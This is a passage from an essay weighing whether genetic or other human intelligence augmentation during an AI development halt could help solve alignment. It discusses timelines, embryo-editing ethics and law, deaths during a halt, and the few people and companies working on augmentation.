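Muehlhauser guessed in 2013 that able but unaugmented people could build Friendly AI in 50 to 150 years if they were not in a race. Suppose again that developers are five years from the deadline and that the halt has a 2 per cent chance of collapsing each year. Unaugmented researchers who need 50 years have a 40 per cent chance of finishing in time, and those who need 150 have a 5 per cent chance. Augmented children have a 46 per cent chance if the method works. So augmentation helps only a little if unaugmented researchers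 need 50 years, but a great deal if they need 150. It would help even more if augmented people were better at recognising a wrong solution, since ordinary researchers might accept one and persuade governments to end the halt too early.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, thinks other improvements could help as much as human enhancement. A reader asked him why the project's description of a longer shutdown left out enhancement. He replied that a few decades might also bring better public understanding, reliable lie detectors and a rule that developers must prove their AI safe. He worried that enhanced children might race to superintelligence faster, or that a million people might use brain implants that made them slightly insane. He also admitted that the topic upsets people, so he would raise it only if he thought it important.

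The reader answered that the extra time was for enhancement, and suspected that the real disagreement was about how hard alignment is. If people today are as far from solving alignment as the ancient Greeks were from landing on the Moon, lie detectors will not be enough. The reader meant a rise of three standard deviations across the whole population. Kokotajlo thought this almost impossible within 30 years and very unlikely within 60, even if a strict ban on AI lasted for a century, because most parents would have to choose enhancement. A small team of augmented researchers would need far fewer willing parents, but it would not make the rest of the world wiser about AI.

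A world that could enforce a halt to AI development might also be less willing to allow augmentation. About 70 countries already have laws against making babies from edited embryos, and campaigners sometimes cite these laws as evidence that humanity can refuse a dangerous technology. Those who want to halt AI and then augment people have to tighten restrictions on AI while relaxing those on embryo editing, and many of the voters and officials who support restricting AI may also support restricting embryo editing.

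Deaths during the halt are another reason to keep it short. About 60 million people die every year, so more than two billion would die during a halt of 38 years. If a Friendly superintelligence could have saved all of them, which is a generous assumption, the halt would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 28 percentage points to save more of the people now alive than it lost. For a halt of 16 years, the figure is about 12 points. Yudkowsky and Soares think extinction is nearly certain without a halt, so in their view a halt could easily reduce the risk by enough. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent could justify either halt only by giving some weight to future generations, as most people do.

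### Raising children for a task

Embryo methods raise an ethical problem that adult methods avoid, because an embryo cannot consent to an unusual genome or a career in AI alignment. A child who grew up knowing that humanity was waiting for a solution would be under enormous pressure, and might feel like a failure for preferring to be a musician.

An ethical programme would have to let the children choose whether to work on alignment, so it would need many more of them. If one in five chose alignment, a team of 100 would require 500 children. If only 7.5 per cent did, the rate at which the highest scorers in the American talent searches became tenured professors, the team would require more than 1,300. All of the children, including those who never worked on AI, would bear the method's medical risks.

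Yudkowsky and Soares accept that augmentation raises ethical difficulties, but say that people must weigh them against letting a superintelligence kill everyone. That argument is strongest when the danger is immediate. While a halt holds, researchers have time to test a method on animals, begin with small changes that protect a child's health, and wait for adult methods that volunteers could consent to. If the halt seemed likely to fail, there would be more pressure to hurry, but children conceived then would be the least likely to grow up in time to help.

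Some parents may choose augmentation for their children's own sake, as others now choose embryos with a lower risk of disease. Yudkowsky and Soares believe that modest enhancement would be worthwhile even without AI. If enough parents agreed, nobody would have to raise a child to do alignment research, and alignment researchers could recruit able adults, as they do now, but from a larger group. The halt would then have to last until augmentation was common.

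### Who is working on it

Very few people work on augmentation to solve alignment. Benson-Tilsen is the most prominent. According to the Genetic Literacy Project's *Singularity crisis ahead?*, he spent seven years at MIRI before deciding that neither he nor anyone else was smart enough to solve the problem. His remark about being the third person working to speed up augmentation is probably only a slight exaggeration.

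Yudkowsky and Soares are trying to recruit more people to work on augmentation. On their If Anyone Builds It web page for biologists and investors, they ask for scientists, funders, regulators and capable generalists. They write that they are not experts in the biology, offer mainly to introduce people to one another, and mention no budget.

Much more money goes to companies with other aims. Preventive, which hopes to edit embryos, raised about $30 million in 2025 to study how to prevent inherited disease. Its work could help with augmentation if it makes editing safer, but it does not need to find the thousands of variants that affect intelligence. Herasight studies those variants, but makes its money from parents choosing among a handful of embryos. Neither company needs to produce anyone more able than Einstein to succeed, so the steps that only strong augmentation requires still depend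 on a few enthusiasts and any donors they can find.
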